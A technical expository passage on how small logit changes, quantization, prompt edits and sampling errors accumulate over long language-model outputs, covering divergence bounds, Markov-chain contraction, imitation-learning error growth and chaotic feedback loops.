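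The relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, is a second measure of the difference between two distributions. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

To bound it, let $u_i$ be the change in logit $i$ divided by $T$, and apply the disturbance gradually, from a fraction $s = 0$ to $s = 1$. The relative entropy then equals

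$$\int_0^1 (1 - s)\,\mathrm{Var}_s(u)\,ds,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_s(u)$ is the variance of the changes under the probabilities at stage $s$. All the $u_i$ lie between $-\delta/T$ and $\delta/T$, so their variance is at most $(\delta/T)^2$. The integral of $1 - s$ is one half, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le \frac{\delta^2}{2T^2}.$$

For small disturbances, this number is far smaller than the total variation bound because it depends on the square of $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $T = 1$, it is 0.005.

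### From one token to a whole text

Suppose the limit $\delta$ holds for every context the two versions of the model might share. Take $\delta = 0.0002$, $T = 1$ and a text of 50,000 tokens.

The direct approach is to match the two versions token by token. While their texts agree, we can draw the next two tokens jointly so that they differ with a probability of at most $\tanh(0.0001)$, or about 0.0001. The whole texts then agree with a probability of at least

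$$(1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.0067.$$

The guarantee is only about 0.7%, although the disturbance at each step is tiny.

Relative entropy gives a much better result because the relative entropy between two whole texts is the sum of the average relative entropies at each step. Here the sum is at most $50{,}000 \times \delta^2/2 = 0.001$. Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, then bounds the difference between the distributions of whole texts by about 0.022, or 2.2%. For $N$ tokens, the general formula is

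$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{2T}.$$

The bound grows with the square root of the text's length because the small changes in log-probability partly cancel across tokens. Matching token by token does not use this cancellation.

| Largest logit change $\delta$ | Guaranteed agreement, token by token | Whole-text difference, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{-11}$ | 11% |
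| 0.01 | about $10^{-109}$ | 112% (empty) |

At $\delta = 0.01$ the second bound also exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Another standard inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, never exceeds 100%, but here it still allows a difference of 96%.

A small bound means that any property of the text has nearly the same probability under both versions. If one version writes a command that deletes a certain file in 5% of its texts, a bound of 2.2% means that the other does so in at most 7.2%. The argument also covers tool calls, as long as the tools respond in the same way to the same history, since they then add nothing to the relative entropy. Because the bound limits only differences in probability, two independent samples of 50,000 tokens will almost certainly differ even when $\delta = 0$.

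### How far real changes move the logits

Wu and Xu ran the same weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different software and number formats. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 in 16 bits, and FP8 in 8 bits. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16. Storing the weights in FP8 is an example of quantization, which uses fewer bits per weight to save memory and time.

The last two columns of the table show the text length at which the whole-text bound reaches 100%. The first uses Wu and Xu's measurement of the average largest logit change, and the second uses their measurement of the average relative entropy.

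| Change | Average largest logit change | Greedy token changed | Length, from logit change | Length, from relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different attention code, FP32 | 0.00006 | 0% | 1 billion | 29 billion |
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.033 | 0.6% | 3,700 | 175,000 |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.26 | 1.8% | 60 | 2,500 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, BF16 | 0.28 | 1.0% | 52 | 2,100 |
| FP32 to FP8 weights | 0.97 | 4.4% | 4 | 190 |

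A limit of $\delta = 0.0002$ is thus realistic for rounding differences in FP32, but not for 16-bit arithmetic. In BF16, processing a prompt together with 49 others moved some logit by 0.28 on average.

Excluding one version with an unusually error-prone attention method, the FP16 and BF16 versions changed the greedy token only at margins below 0.25. With FP8 weights, the token changed at margins up to 1. This matches the margin certificate, since larger logit changes can close larger margins.

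The two length columns differ by a factor of 27 to 48 because the largest change usually affects a token the model would hardly ever choose. With Wu and Xu's vocabulary of 152,064 entries, the total variation distance averaged only about 7% of the bound $\delta/2T$. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows why. For small changes, the relative entropy is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising the logit of one of two equally likely tokens by $\delta$ and lowering the other's by $\delta$ gives a relative entropy of $\delta^2/2$ if the two tokens hold all the probability, but nearly zero if both are very unlikely.

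The last column is an estimate, not a guarantee, because it assumes that the average over 500 first tokens also holds for the contexts of a long run. Wu and Xu warn that longer contexts may behave differently. If the assumption holds, changing from FP32 to FP16 could alter the distribution of 50,000-token texts by at most 53%, while the bound for BF16 would be too large to rule anything out.

An agent's performance can stay the same even when the bound is empty. Given enough text, a statistician could distinguish two versions of a model by their slight preferences between synonyms, even if both completed the same tasks. Wu and Xu note that a model's average benchmark scores rarely change when it moves to new serving software.

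Editing a prompt can change logits at least as much as quantization does. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that answers to original and paraphrased prompts agree less as more tokens change. With Llama 3.1, swapping the gender in a prompt raised the share of changed answers by at most 3 percentage points above the baseline, while an edit labeled "uncertain" raised it by up to 12. On one task, the "uncertain" edit also raised the relative entropy by 0.505 for the 70-billion-parameter model. If each answer was a single token sampled at temperature 1, the bound $\delta^2/2$ implies that some logit moved by at least 1.0 on at least one prompt. If a shift of that size occurred at every token, the whole-text bound would rule nothing out after four tokens.

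### The Dobrushin coefficient

The whole-text bound lets differences accumulate, but sampling noise can also erase them. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its Dobrushin coefficient is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from any two starting states. For example, if state 1 leads to states 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and state 2 leads to them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the coefficient is 0.3.

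The coefficient is a Lipschitz constant for probability distributions. *Exponential forgetting of smoothing distributions for pairwise Markov models* (2021) gives the standard result that one step multiplies the total variation distance between any two distributions by at most this coefficient, and that the bound over several steps is the product of their coefficients. A coefficient below 1 therefore makes the chain a contraction on distributions, even though individual paths are random. In the two-state example, the influence of the starting state after ten steps is at most $0.3^{10}$, or about 0.000006.

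To bound the coefficient, we can look for probability that all starting states have in common. In the example, both states lead to state 1 with probability at least 0.4 and to state 2 with probability at least 0.3, an overlap of 0.7. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Doeblin Curves*, describe this overlap, the Doeblin coefficient, as the highest probability with which jointly drawn next states from all starting points can coincide. The Dobrushin coefficient is at most 1 minus the overlap. (Some authors use the name the other way round. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) calls the overlap itself the Dobrushin coefficient and interprets it as the worst-case chance of forgetting the start in one step.)

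Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, applied this theory to models with a fixed window of $K$ tokens. The state is the text in the window, and each new token pushes out the oldest one once the window is full. If every token always has a positive probability, the chain has a single long-run distribution over windows, whatever the prompt was. After $n$ tokens, each transition probability differs from its long-run value by at most

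$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in $K$ steps.

Temperature had a large effect in their toy model, which had two tokens and a window of three. The chain converged after about 30 steps at $T = 2$ and 300 steps at $T = 1$, but had not converged after a million steps at $T = 0.2$.

For a realistic vocabulary, the guarantee is almost nothing. A single step gives no contraction, because two windows that differ in their newest token still differ after the next one. We have to wait until the whole window has been replaced. Take a window of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, and suppose every token always has a probability of at least $10^{-10}$. From any start, each particular window then has a probability of at least $(10^{-10})^{1000}$ after 1,000 steps. There are $150{,}000^{1000}$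 possible windows, so the guaranteed overlap is

$$\left(150{,}000 \times 10^{-10}\right)^{1000} = (1.5 \times 10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 10^{-4824}.$$

The bound on the influence of the start halves only after about $10^{4824}$ windows of text. Even this guarantee does not hold for common samplers that give unlikely tokens a probability of zero. The true overlap may be far larger, but this argument cannot prove it. Lee and colleagues note that such coefficients often take trivial values, and they developed curves that can detect contraction in some of those cases. They applied the curves to noisy circuits and iterative algorithms, not to language models.

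The fixed window is a further restriction. If an agent's software always keeps the task at the front of the context, two runs with different tasks can never reach the same state, so the Dobrushin coefficient stays at 1.

### Forgetting the wording and forgetting the task

In measurements, the influence of early text on real models fades much faster than the guarantee requires, but more slowly than a useful contraction would imply. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (Kim, 2026) measured how much the next-token distribution of a model with 0.5 billion parameters changed when only the last $w$ tokens of the context were kept. For windows of 2 to 256 tokens, the change fell roughly like $w^{-0.44}$ on books and $w^{-0.38}$ on Python code. A power law fitted better than the exponential decay that a Dobrushin coefficient below 1 would produce. At these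 rates, reducing the change tenfold requires a window about 190 times as long for books and 430 times as long for code.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compares two prompts followed by the same human-written text. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference between the hidden states (the vectors inside the network) shrank as $t^{-0.55}$ to $t^{-0.7}$ after $t$ tokens. Xiang also proved a bound that falls almost as fast as $1/t$, but its constant is so large that it gives no useful limit at the lengths measured.

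Fading of this kind could matter for the whole-text bound, which sums the squared logit changes. If these changes faded like $t^{-0.7}$, the sum would stay bounded however long the text was, and a prompt edit that initially moved the logits by 0.1 could change the distribution of whole texts by at most about 9%. If they faded like $t^{-0.5}$ or more slowly, the sum would grow without limit as the text got longer. This is only an illustration, because Xiang measured average changes in hidden states, not worst-case changes in logits.

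But an agent's prompt contains its task, so forgetting the start of the text would mean forgetting the task. Xiang links this forgetting to chatbots gradually ceasing to follow instructions given at the start of a conversation.

*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this loss. In the process it studies, a model repeatedly picks one word of a sentence and replaces it with a new sample. At a high enough temperature, the average number of words in which two sentences differ shrinks at every step, so the process contracts. In one run, a sentence about preferring green apples to red ones became a sentence about a committee's papers after 3,500 steps.

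Contraction can be useful if it erases only the wording. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) models repeated paraphrasing as a Markov chain that rewrites one sentence at a time. In the simplest case, with $n$ independent sentences and a probability $a$ of accepting each rewrite, the distance from the long-run distribution after $k$ attempts is at most $n e^{-ak/n}$. For ten sentences and $a = 0.5$, the bound falls below 1% after 139 attempts.

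Ponde and colleagues preserve the content by restricting the chain's states to texts that share the same meaning. To get the same kind of contraction in an agent, its designers would need a reliable way to decide which contexts describe the same task.

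## How errors grow over many generated steps

A mistake in generated text stays in the context and can influence every later step. The recursion $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon$ leaves this out because it assumes that each step depends only on the one before. We need a version in which each step depends on the whole history.

### Errors in a context that keeps every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) derived such a version in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*. Their model reads the input and all steps so far, computes a vector for the next step and appends it. When all earlier steps are correct, as they are in training, the model's error at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. In a real run the model reads its own earlier steps, and the error can grow to a larger value $r_t$.

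Let $a_{t,i}$ be the largest spectral norm, over all inputs, of the Jacobian of step $t$ with respect to step $i$. If the errors are small enough to treat the model as linear, then

$$r_t \le \varepsilon_t + \sum_{i<t} a_{t,i}\, r_i.$$

Substituting this inequality into itself follows each error along every route it can take. With three steps, an error in step 1 reaches step 3 directly, with factor $a_{3,1}$, and also through step 2, with factor $a_{3,2}\,a_{2,1}$. In general, the amplification factor from step $i$ to the final step $T$ is

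$$\rho_{T,i} = a_{T,i} + \sum_{k=i+1}^{T-1} a_{T,k}\,\rho_{k,i}.$$

It multiplies the norms along each path from $i$ to $T$ and adds up the products over all paths.

The full lemma also covers larger errors. Suppose the loss changes by at most $C_1$ times the change in the model's output, and the Jacobian itself has Lipschitz constant $C_2$. Treating step $t$ as linear then adds an error of at most

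$$h_t = \frac{C_2}{2}\Big(\sum_{i<t} r_i\Big)^2,$$

and the loss after the model's own steps differs from the loss after correct steps by at most

$$C_1\Big(h_T + \sum_{t<T} \rho_{T,t}\,(\varepsilon_t + h_t)\Big).$$

The terms $h_t$ contain the errors $r_i$ of the real run, which we wanted to predict, so we can get a number from the lemma only after measuring or bounding these errors in another way.

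The lemma also doesn't account for sampling when it is applied to text. Li and colleagues treat the output of a step as the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, but a sampler appends a single token. If the model gives "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, the average lies midway between their embeddings. The text will contain only one of the two words, and the lemma has no term for the difference between that word's embedding and the average.

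### Why norms below one are not enough

When each step depends only on the previous one, a norm below one makes old errors fade. In a growing context it may not. Suppose every earlier step influences every later one with the same norm $a$. The factor between two steps at distance $m$ is then

$$a(1+a)^{m-1}.$$

With $a = 0.05$, the direct effect of an error is a twentieth of its size, but at a distance of 200 steps the total factor is about 823 because there are so many indirect paths. For example, more than $10^{15}$ paths pass through exactly nine intermediate steps. Each contributes only about $10^{-13}$, but together they account for about 110 of the 823.

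The bound stays finite at any length if the summed influence of all earlier steps on each new step is at most some $q$ below one. If every step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and each error so far is at most $\varepsilon/(1-q)$, the next one is at most $\varepsilon + q\varepsilon/(1-q) = \varepsilon/(1-q)$. If each earlier step has influence $a = 0.05$, the sum reaches one after 20 steps.

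The bound also depends on how the influence is spread over the context.

| Influence on each new step | Sum | Error bound at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 from the previous step only | 0.9 | $10\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.9 shared equally by all earlier steps | 0.9 | $5\,\varepsilon$ |
| 2 shared equally by all earlier steps | 2 | $399\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.05 from each earlier step | rises to 9.95 | about $16{,}500\,\varepsilon$ |
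| 2 from the previous step only | 2 | about $10^{60}\,\varepsilon$ |

If the influence of all earlier steps on the next step adds up to 2, errors grow exponentially when all of that influence comes from the latest step, but only linearly when the earlier steps share it equally. Attention may spread influence in this way, since its weights add up to one at any context length. However, changing one token also changes the weights themselves, and this effect can be much larger.

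A sum below one is sufficient to keep the error bounded, but not necessary. For example, if every later step depended only on a plan written in step 1, a summed influence of 5 would give an error of at most $6\varepsilon$.

Li and colleagues proved that training can produce a contracting process in a simplified case. Their one-layer transformers learn to write out the steps of gradient descent as it fits a linear or quadratic function to examples. In the linear case, the Jacobian of each step is close to $I - \frac{\eta}{n}XX^\top$, where $X$ holds the $n$ example inputs and $\eta$ is the step size. Its norm is typically below one and each step depends only on the latest estimate, so errors shrink geometrically over later steps. For quadratic functions, the proof also requires the first estimate to point in exactly the right direction and have at least three quarters of the right length.

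This task is unusually favorable because gradient descent corrects its own errors, so the effect of a disturbance fades even in the exact computation. In long division, by contrast, a wrong remainder changes every digit after it.

### Tests on graph algorithms

To test the lemma on language models, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-1.5B, Llama-1B and Gemma-2B to run classical algorithms on graphs of 10 nodes. For 1 to 6 reasoning steps, they compared the bound with the actual gap between the loss after the model's own steps and the loss after correct steps. The results below are for one of the algorithms, Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths by repeatedly improving its estimates.

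| Steps | Qwen gap | Qwen bound | Llama gap | Llama bound | Gemma gap | Gemma bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 3,300 | 0.09 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 54,000 | 0.48 | 35,000 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 550,000 | 1.21 | 76,000 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 1.84 | 4.3 million | 2.11 | 320,000 |

Li and colleagues report a bound about 8 times the gap for Qwen and $10^5$ to $10^6$ times the gap for the other two models. Most of the difference comes from $C_2$, which they estimated at about 5 for Qwen and 1,000 to 3,200 for the others.

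Even the Qwen figures are not guarantees. The lemma requires the largest Jacobian norm over all possible inputs, but Li and colleagues used the largest one in their dataset, which they estimated by power iteration. They estimated $C_2$ from pairs of nearby inputs in the same data. All these values can be too low.

The paper describes the growth of the loss as exponential, but its data don't establish this. Exponential growth would multiply the gap by the same factor at every step, but the factor falls from 3.1 to 1.9 to 1.8 for Qwen and from 6.0 to 2.8 to 2.2 for Llama. A power law would fit these few points at least as well. The Qwen bound roughly doubles with each step and would exceed $10^{14}$ after 50 steps if it kept doubling.

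The measured norms are also far from the condition for stability. On Bellman–Ford with five steps, Qwen's amplification factors added up to 177, which corresponds to a norm of about 2.65 if all pairs of steps have the same norm. The lowest sum in these tests was 9.3, on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which corresponds to a common norm of 0.79. Even at that norm, the summed influence of four earlier steps would be about 3.2.

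Li and colleagues then tried to make the models more stable through training. They removed 80 to 90 percent of the intermediate steps from the graph examples, which leaves fewer paths for an error to spread. They also trained with coarsely rounded weights, which they expected to penalize large Jacobians. On Dijkstra, rounding to one bit per weight lowered the summed amplification from 34.4 to 9.3. The errors the models introduced at each step rose by a factor of 1.6, but accuracy increased from 73.1% to 76.2%.

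The complete method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.6 percentage points across five graph algorithms and two symbolic tasks. Its advantage was 3.5 points on inputs 10% longer than those in training, but every method fell below 25% accuracy on the graph tasks when inputs were 20% longer.

Lower amplification alone does not explain these gains. On Bellman–Ford, one-bit weights gave both the lowest amplification and the lowest accuracy, 69.6%, because the model made larger errors at each step. Four-bit weights reached 80.3% accuracy, although summed amplification was only 6% lower than with full precision.

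### Imitation learning

A second line of theory counts wrong actions instead of measuring distances. In imitation learning, a learner uses recorded runs of an expert to learn to choose the same action in each situation. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats every recorded action as a separate prediction task. Training a language model to predict the next token of human text is a special case of behavior cloning, where the context is the situation and the token is the action.

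Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's losses can grow with the square of the run's length. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it has followed the expert exactly. After its first mistake it may reach situations that no recording contains, and every remaining step may go wrong. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is then at most

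$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this is about 5, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not make later mistakes more likely. The growth is quadratic rather than exponential because each step counts as at most one mistake, however far the learner has strayed.

Mistakes add less loss if the expert can show the learner how to recover from them. In DAgger, an algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner is trained on those actions. If the expert can recover from any single wrong action with a limited amount of extra loss, the total loss grows only linearly with $T$.

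Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the dependence on length altogether under other conditions. Their learner minimizes the logarithmic loss, as language models do in pretraining. Let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models and $R$ the largest possible total reward for a run. If the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation and is itself one of the candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

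$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

The proof works with whole runs. The learner and expert visit the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at least once is the same whichever is in control. Moving to the learner's own situations therefore adds no extra loss. For the bound to hold at every length, the chance of a first mistake per step must fall roughly like $1/T$. This is possible because longer recordings contain more information and the learner uses the same weights at every step. Without shared weights, $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$.

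The bound is weak for large networks because they allow so many candidates. With a billion weights of 16 bits each, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and the bound drops below 1 only after some 90 billion complete runs. Finer measures of complexity can lower this figure.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the shortfall did not grow with length for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did when a transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. They measured complexity by the logarithm of the product of the weight matrices' norms, the same product that gives a network's simplest Lipschitz bound.

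No choice of weights is likely to reproduce the distribution of human text exactly, so human text probably violates the condition that the expert is among the candidates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole texts, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no text in common. Even if the best available model has an error of only $\varepsilon^2$, next-token training on texts of $T$ tokens can choose a model whose error grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 T$ until it reaches a constant. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, the guarantee may be lost after roughly 10,000 tokens.

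Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no training objective that adds up losses over single tokens can avoid this linear growth in the worst case. Another method can avoid it but requires impractical amounts of computation.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a much worse result for robots and other systems whose actions are vectors. They assume a very stable system, in which every disturbance fades exponentially. If two runs have states $x_t, x'_t$ and actions $u_t, u'_t$, then

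$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\lambda^t \|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k \le t} \lambda^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

for some $C \ge 1$ and $\lambda < 1$. This holds both for the system alone and for the system under the expert's control.

Even so, for some collections of such systems, every learner of a broad type fails on at least one system. The learner's policy has to be smooth, depend only on the current state, and use no randomness that varies with the state. Its error on the expert's recordings can be tiny, but its error in use on that system grows like $1.05^T$ times that value, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. After 200 steps, this factor is about 17,000.

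The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it will face. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would not imitate the expert. A learner that imitates the expert makes one of the systems unstable, and its small errors then grow exponentially in that system.

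The stability that matters is that of the system under the learner's own control. If this combination satisfies the inequality above and the learner's policy has Lipschitz constant $L$, the total error in use is at most

$$\frac{C\,(2 + L)}{1 - \lambda}$$

times the total error on the expert's data. For $C = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ the factor is 30 at any length. A contraction proof for the environment, or for the expert in the environment, is therefore not enough. If the system itself may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth from recordings alone.

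### Which assumptions fit text generation

These results differ largely because they count errors differently. The results of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues require a learner that usually chooses exactly the expert's action. This is possible with a finite vocabulary, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that it is not possible with continuous actions, because a learner can be within a millionth of the expert's action everywhere and still never match it exactly.

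| Result | Growth with length | Fit with text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | at most quadratic | good, if each step has a bounded cost |
| Foster and colleagues | none | partial: the weights are shared, but the model may be unable to match human text |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | at least linear in the worst case | good for training on human text |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | exponential in the worst case | poor: tokens are discrete and the model reads the whole history |

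Choosing a token also removes small errors, because under greedy decoding a disturbance too small to change the highest-scoring token leaves the text unchanged. The lemma of Li and colleagues still carries these disturbances forward, so it can greatly overstate how much rounding errors grow. If a disturbance does change the token, the error jumps to the distance between the two tokens' embeddings.

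Some models reason by feeding vectors instead of tokens back into the network. They lack the protection that tokens provide and are closer to the continuous setting, although they still read more than the latest state.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own runs. Like DAgger, it exposes the model to the consequences of its mistakes. But no expert supplies the right action, so DAgger's bound does not apply.

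### Whether a constant error rate dooms long outputs

A well-known argument concludes that language models must fail at long outputs. If every token has an independent probability $e$ of a fatal error, a text of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$(1 - e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$ this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% for 10,000. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of this kind. At a New York University seminar in September 2025 he declared that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. (Autoregressive models generate each token from the ones before it.)

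Criticism of the formula concerns its assumptions. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that the formula treats every error as unrecoverable, which may not describe systems that check their work. A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

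To see how much corrections matter, suppose a run goes off track with probability $e$ at each token and, once off track, returns with probability $c$ at each token. In the long run, it is on track a fraction $c/(c+e)$ of the time. With $e = 0.001$ and $c = 0.01$, the probability of being on track is still about 91% after 10,000 tokens. This process is a contraction because each token multiplies the influence of the starting state by $1 - e - c = 0.989$.

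Majumdar (2026), *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, formalizes the pessimistic argument by assuming that such corrections are impossible, so later tokens can never bring a text closer to the correct one. It also assumes that every step has at least a fixed probability of failure. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct text decays exponentially with its length. Majumdar suggests counting only errors from which the intended meaning cannot be recovered. This makes the first assumption more plausible, but the failure rate is then much lower, and it is less clear that every step has a fixed minimum risk.

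Majumdar also argues that errors spread less in code, where most dependencies are local, than in poetry. The theorem does not establish this difference, because its bound for local dependencies still allows exponential decay. There is better support for the result that a perfect checker, which finds and repairs errors during generation, can only slow the decay.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become more predictable as the text grows. If 5% of 10,000 tokens are critical, each with a fatal error rate of 0.001, and the others have no fatal errors, the chance of success is 61%. This is much higher than if every token had that error rate, but the chance of success still decays exponentially with length if the share of critical tokens is fixed. The decay is slower than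 exponential only if the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text, as Arbuzov and colleagues expect for many tasks.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), which analyzes text generation as imitation learning, found that errors accumulate in text from GPT-2. It also argues that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts human text, reflects the average error per step and doesn't capture this accumulation. The rate $e$ therefore has to be measured on the model's own text.

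In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a simple model adds a constant $c$ times the failure probability of every earlier step to that of each new step. If the first step fails with probability $q$, step $t$ fails with probability

$$q\,(1 + c)^{t-1}.$$

This formula has the same form as the path sum with equal norms. With $q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.05$, the failure probability at step 100 is 12.5%. The formula is an approximation that holds while its values stay below one, and nobody has fitted $c$ to data.

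*LongProc* (2025) is a benchmark in which models follow a procedure and write out long structured results. If the error rate per entry were constant, a model with 90% accuracy at 1,000 tokens would have 43% at 8,000. Most models did worse on long outputs than a constant rate would predict from their accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, so their error rates rose with length. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the constant-rate prediction on two tasks. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the results show that corrections do not automatically outweigh the harm from earlier mistakes.

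An agent can rewrite a faulty function, but some errors are irreversible, such as sending a mistaken email. If one error in a hundred is irreversible and $e = 0.001$, the chance of avoiding all irreversible errors is 90% over 10,000 tokens and 37% over 100,000. The original formula holds for these errors even if the agent repairs all the others, as long as the rate of irreversible errors per token stays constant.

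## Contraction and chaos measured in language model feedback loops

When a model's output becomes its next input, small differences can fade or grow from one round to the next, and researchers can measure which happens. The most detailed measurements come from *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026), where open language models received the average embedding of their own next-token distribution instead of a single chosen token. Because this loop doesn't jump between tokens, it has a derivative, so contraction and chaos keep their exact mathematical meaning. Chaos here is bounded motion that never repeats and has a positive Lyapunov exponent.

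### A loop without sampling

The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector $x$ in place of a token. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability at temperature $T$, the next input is

$$F(x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\, e_i, \qquad p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(z(x)/T).$$

For example, if the model gives "it" a probability of 0.7 and "there" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. This vector replaces the old one, so the context never grows. As the temperature approaches zero, the average becomes the embedding of the top token, and the loop becomes greedy decoding with a one-token context.

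Jones studied Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct most closely. Besides the temperature, Jones also varied steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state at a middle layer. The main steering vector was the average difference between the internal states for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones.

Depending on these two settings, the loop settled into a repeating cycle or moved chaotically. Random steering vectors produced at least as much chaos, and 11 of 14 models became chaotic at some temperatures without any steering, so the chaos did not depend on the philosophical content. In one region, stronger steering made a 3-step cycle double to 6 steps, then 12, then 24, and so on. The spacing between successive doublings shrank by a factor that reached 4.6688. Many simple systems become chaotic in the same way, with a factor that approaches 4.6692, known as Feigenbaum's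 constant.

### The derivative and the threshold temperature

Let $h(x)$ be the network's final vector and $J$ its Jacobian with respect to $x$. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses the same embeddings for reading tokens and for computing logits, so the logit of token $i$ is the dot product of $e_i$ and $h$. If $h$ changes slightly, each probability changes by $p_i/T$ times the difference between that token's logit change and the average logit change. Multiplying these changes by the embeddings and adding them up gives

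$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\, J, \qquad \Sigma_p = \sum_i p_i\,(e_i - m)(e_i - m)^\top,$$

where $m$ is the average embedding. The matrix $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the embeddings, which is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings and zero when one token has all of it.

This formula leads to a proof of contraction at high temperature. In any single direction, the embeddings lie in an interval no longer than $D$, the largest distance between two embeddings. The variance of numbers in such an interval is at most $D^2/4$, which occurs when half the probability sits at each end. The spectral norm of $\Sigma_p$ is therefore at most $D^2/4$. If $L$ is the largest spectral norm of $J$ over all weighted averages of embeddings, the loop is a contraction whenever

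$$T > T_* = \frac{D^2 L}{4}.$$

By Banach's theorem, every starting vector then leads to the same fixed point.

For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings 1 and −1 and the network computes $h = gx$, the loop is $F(x) = \tanh(gx/T)$ and the threshold for $T$ is $|g|$. With $g = 2$ and $T = 4$, every start leads to 0. With $g = 2$ and $T = 1$, positive starts lead to about 0.96 and negative ones to about −0.96, so the loop preserves only the sign of its start. With $g = -2$ and $T = 1$, the loop ends up alternating between these two values.

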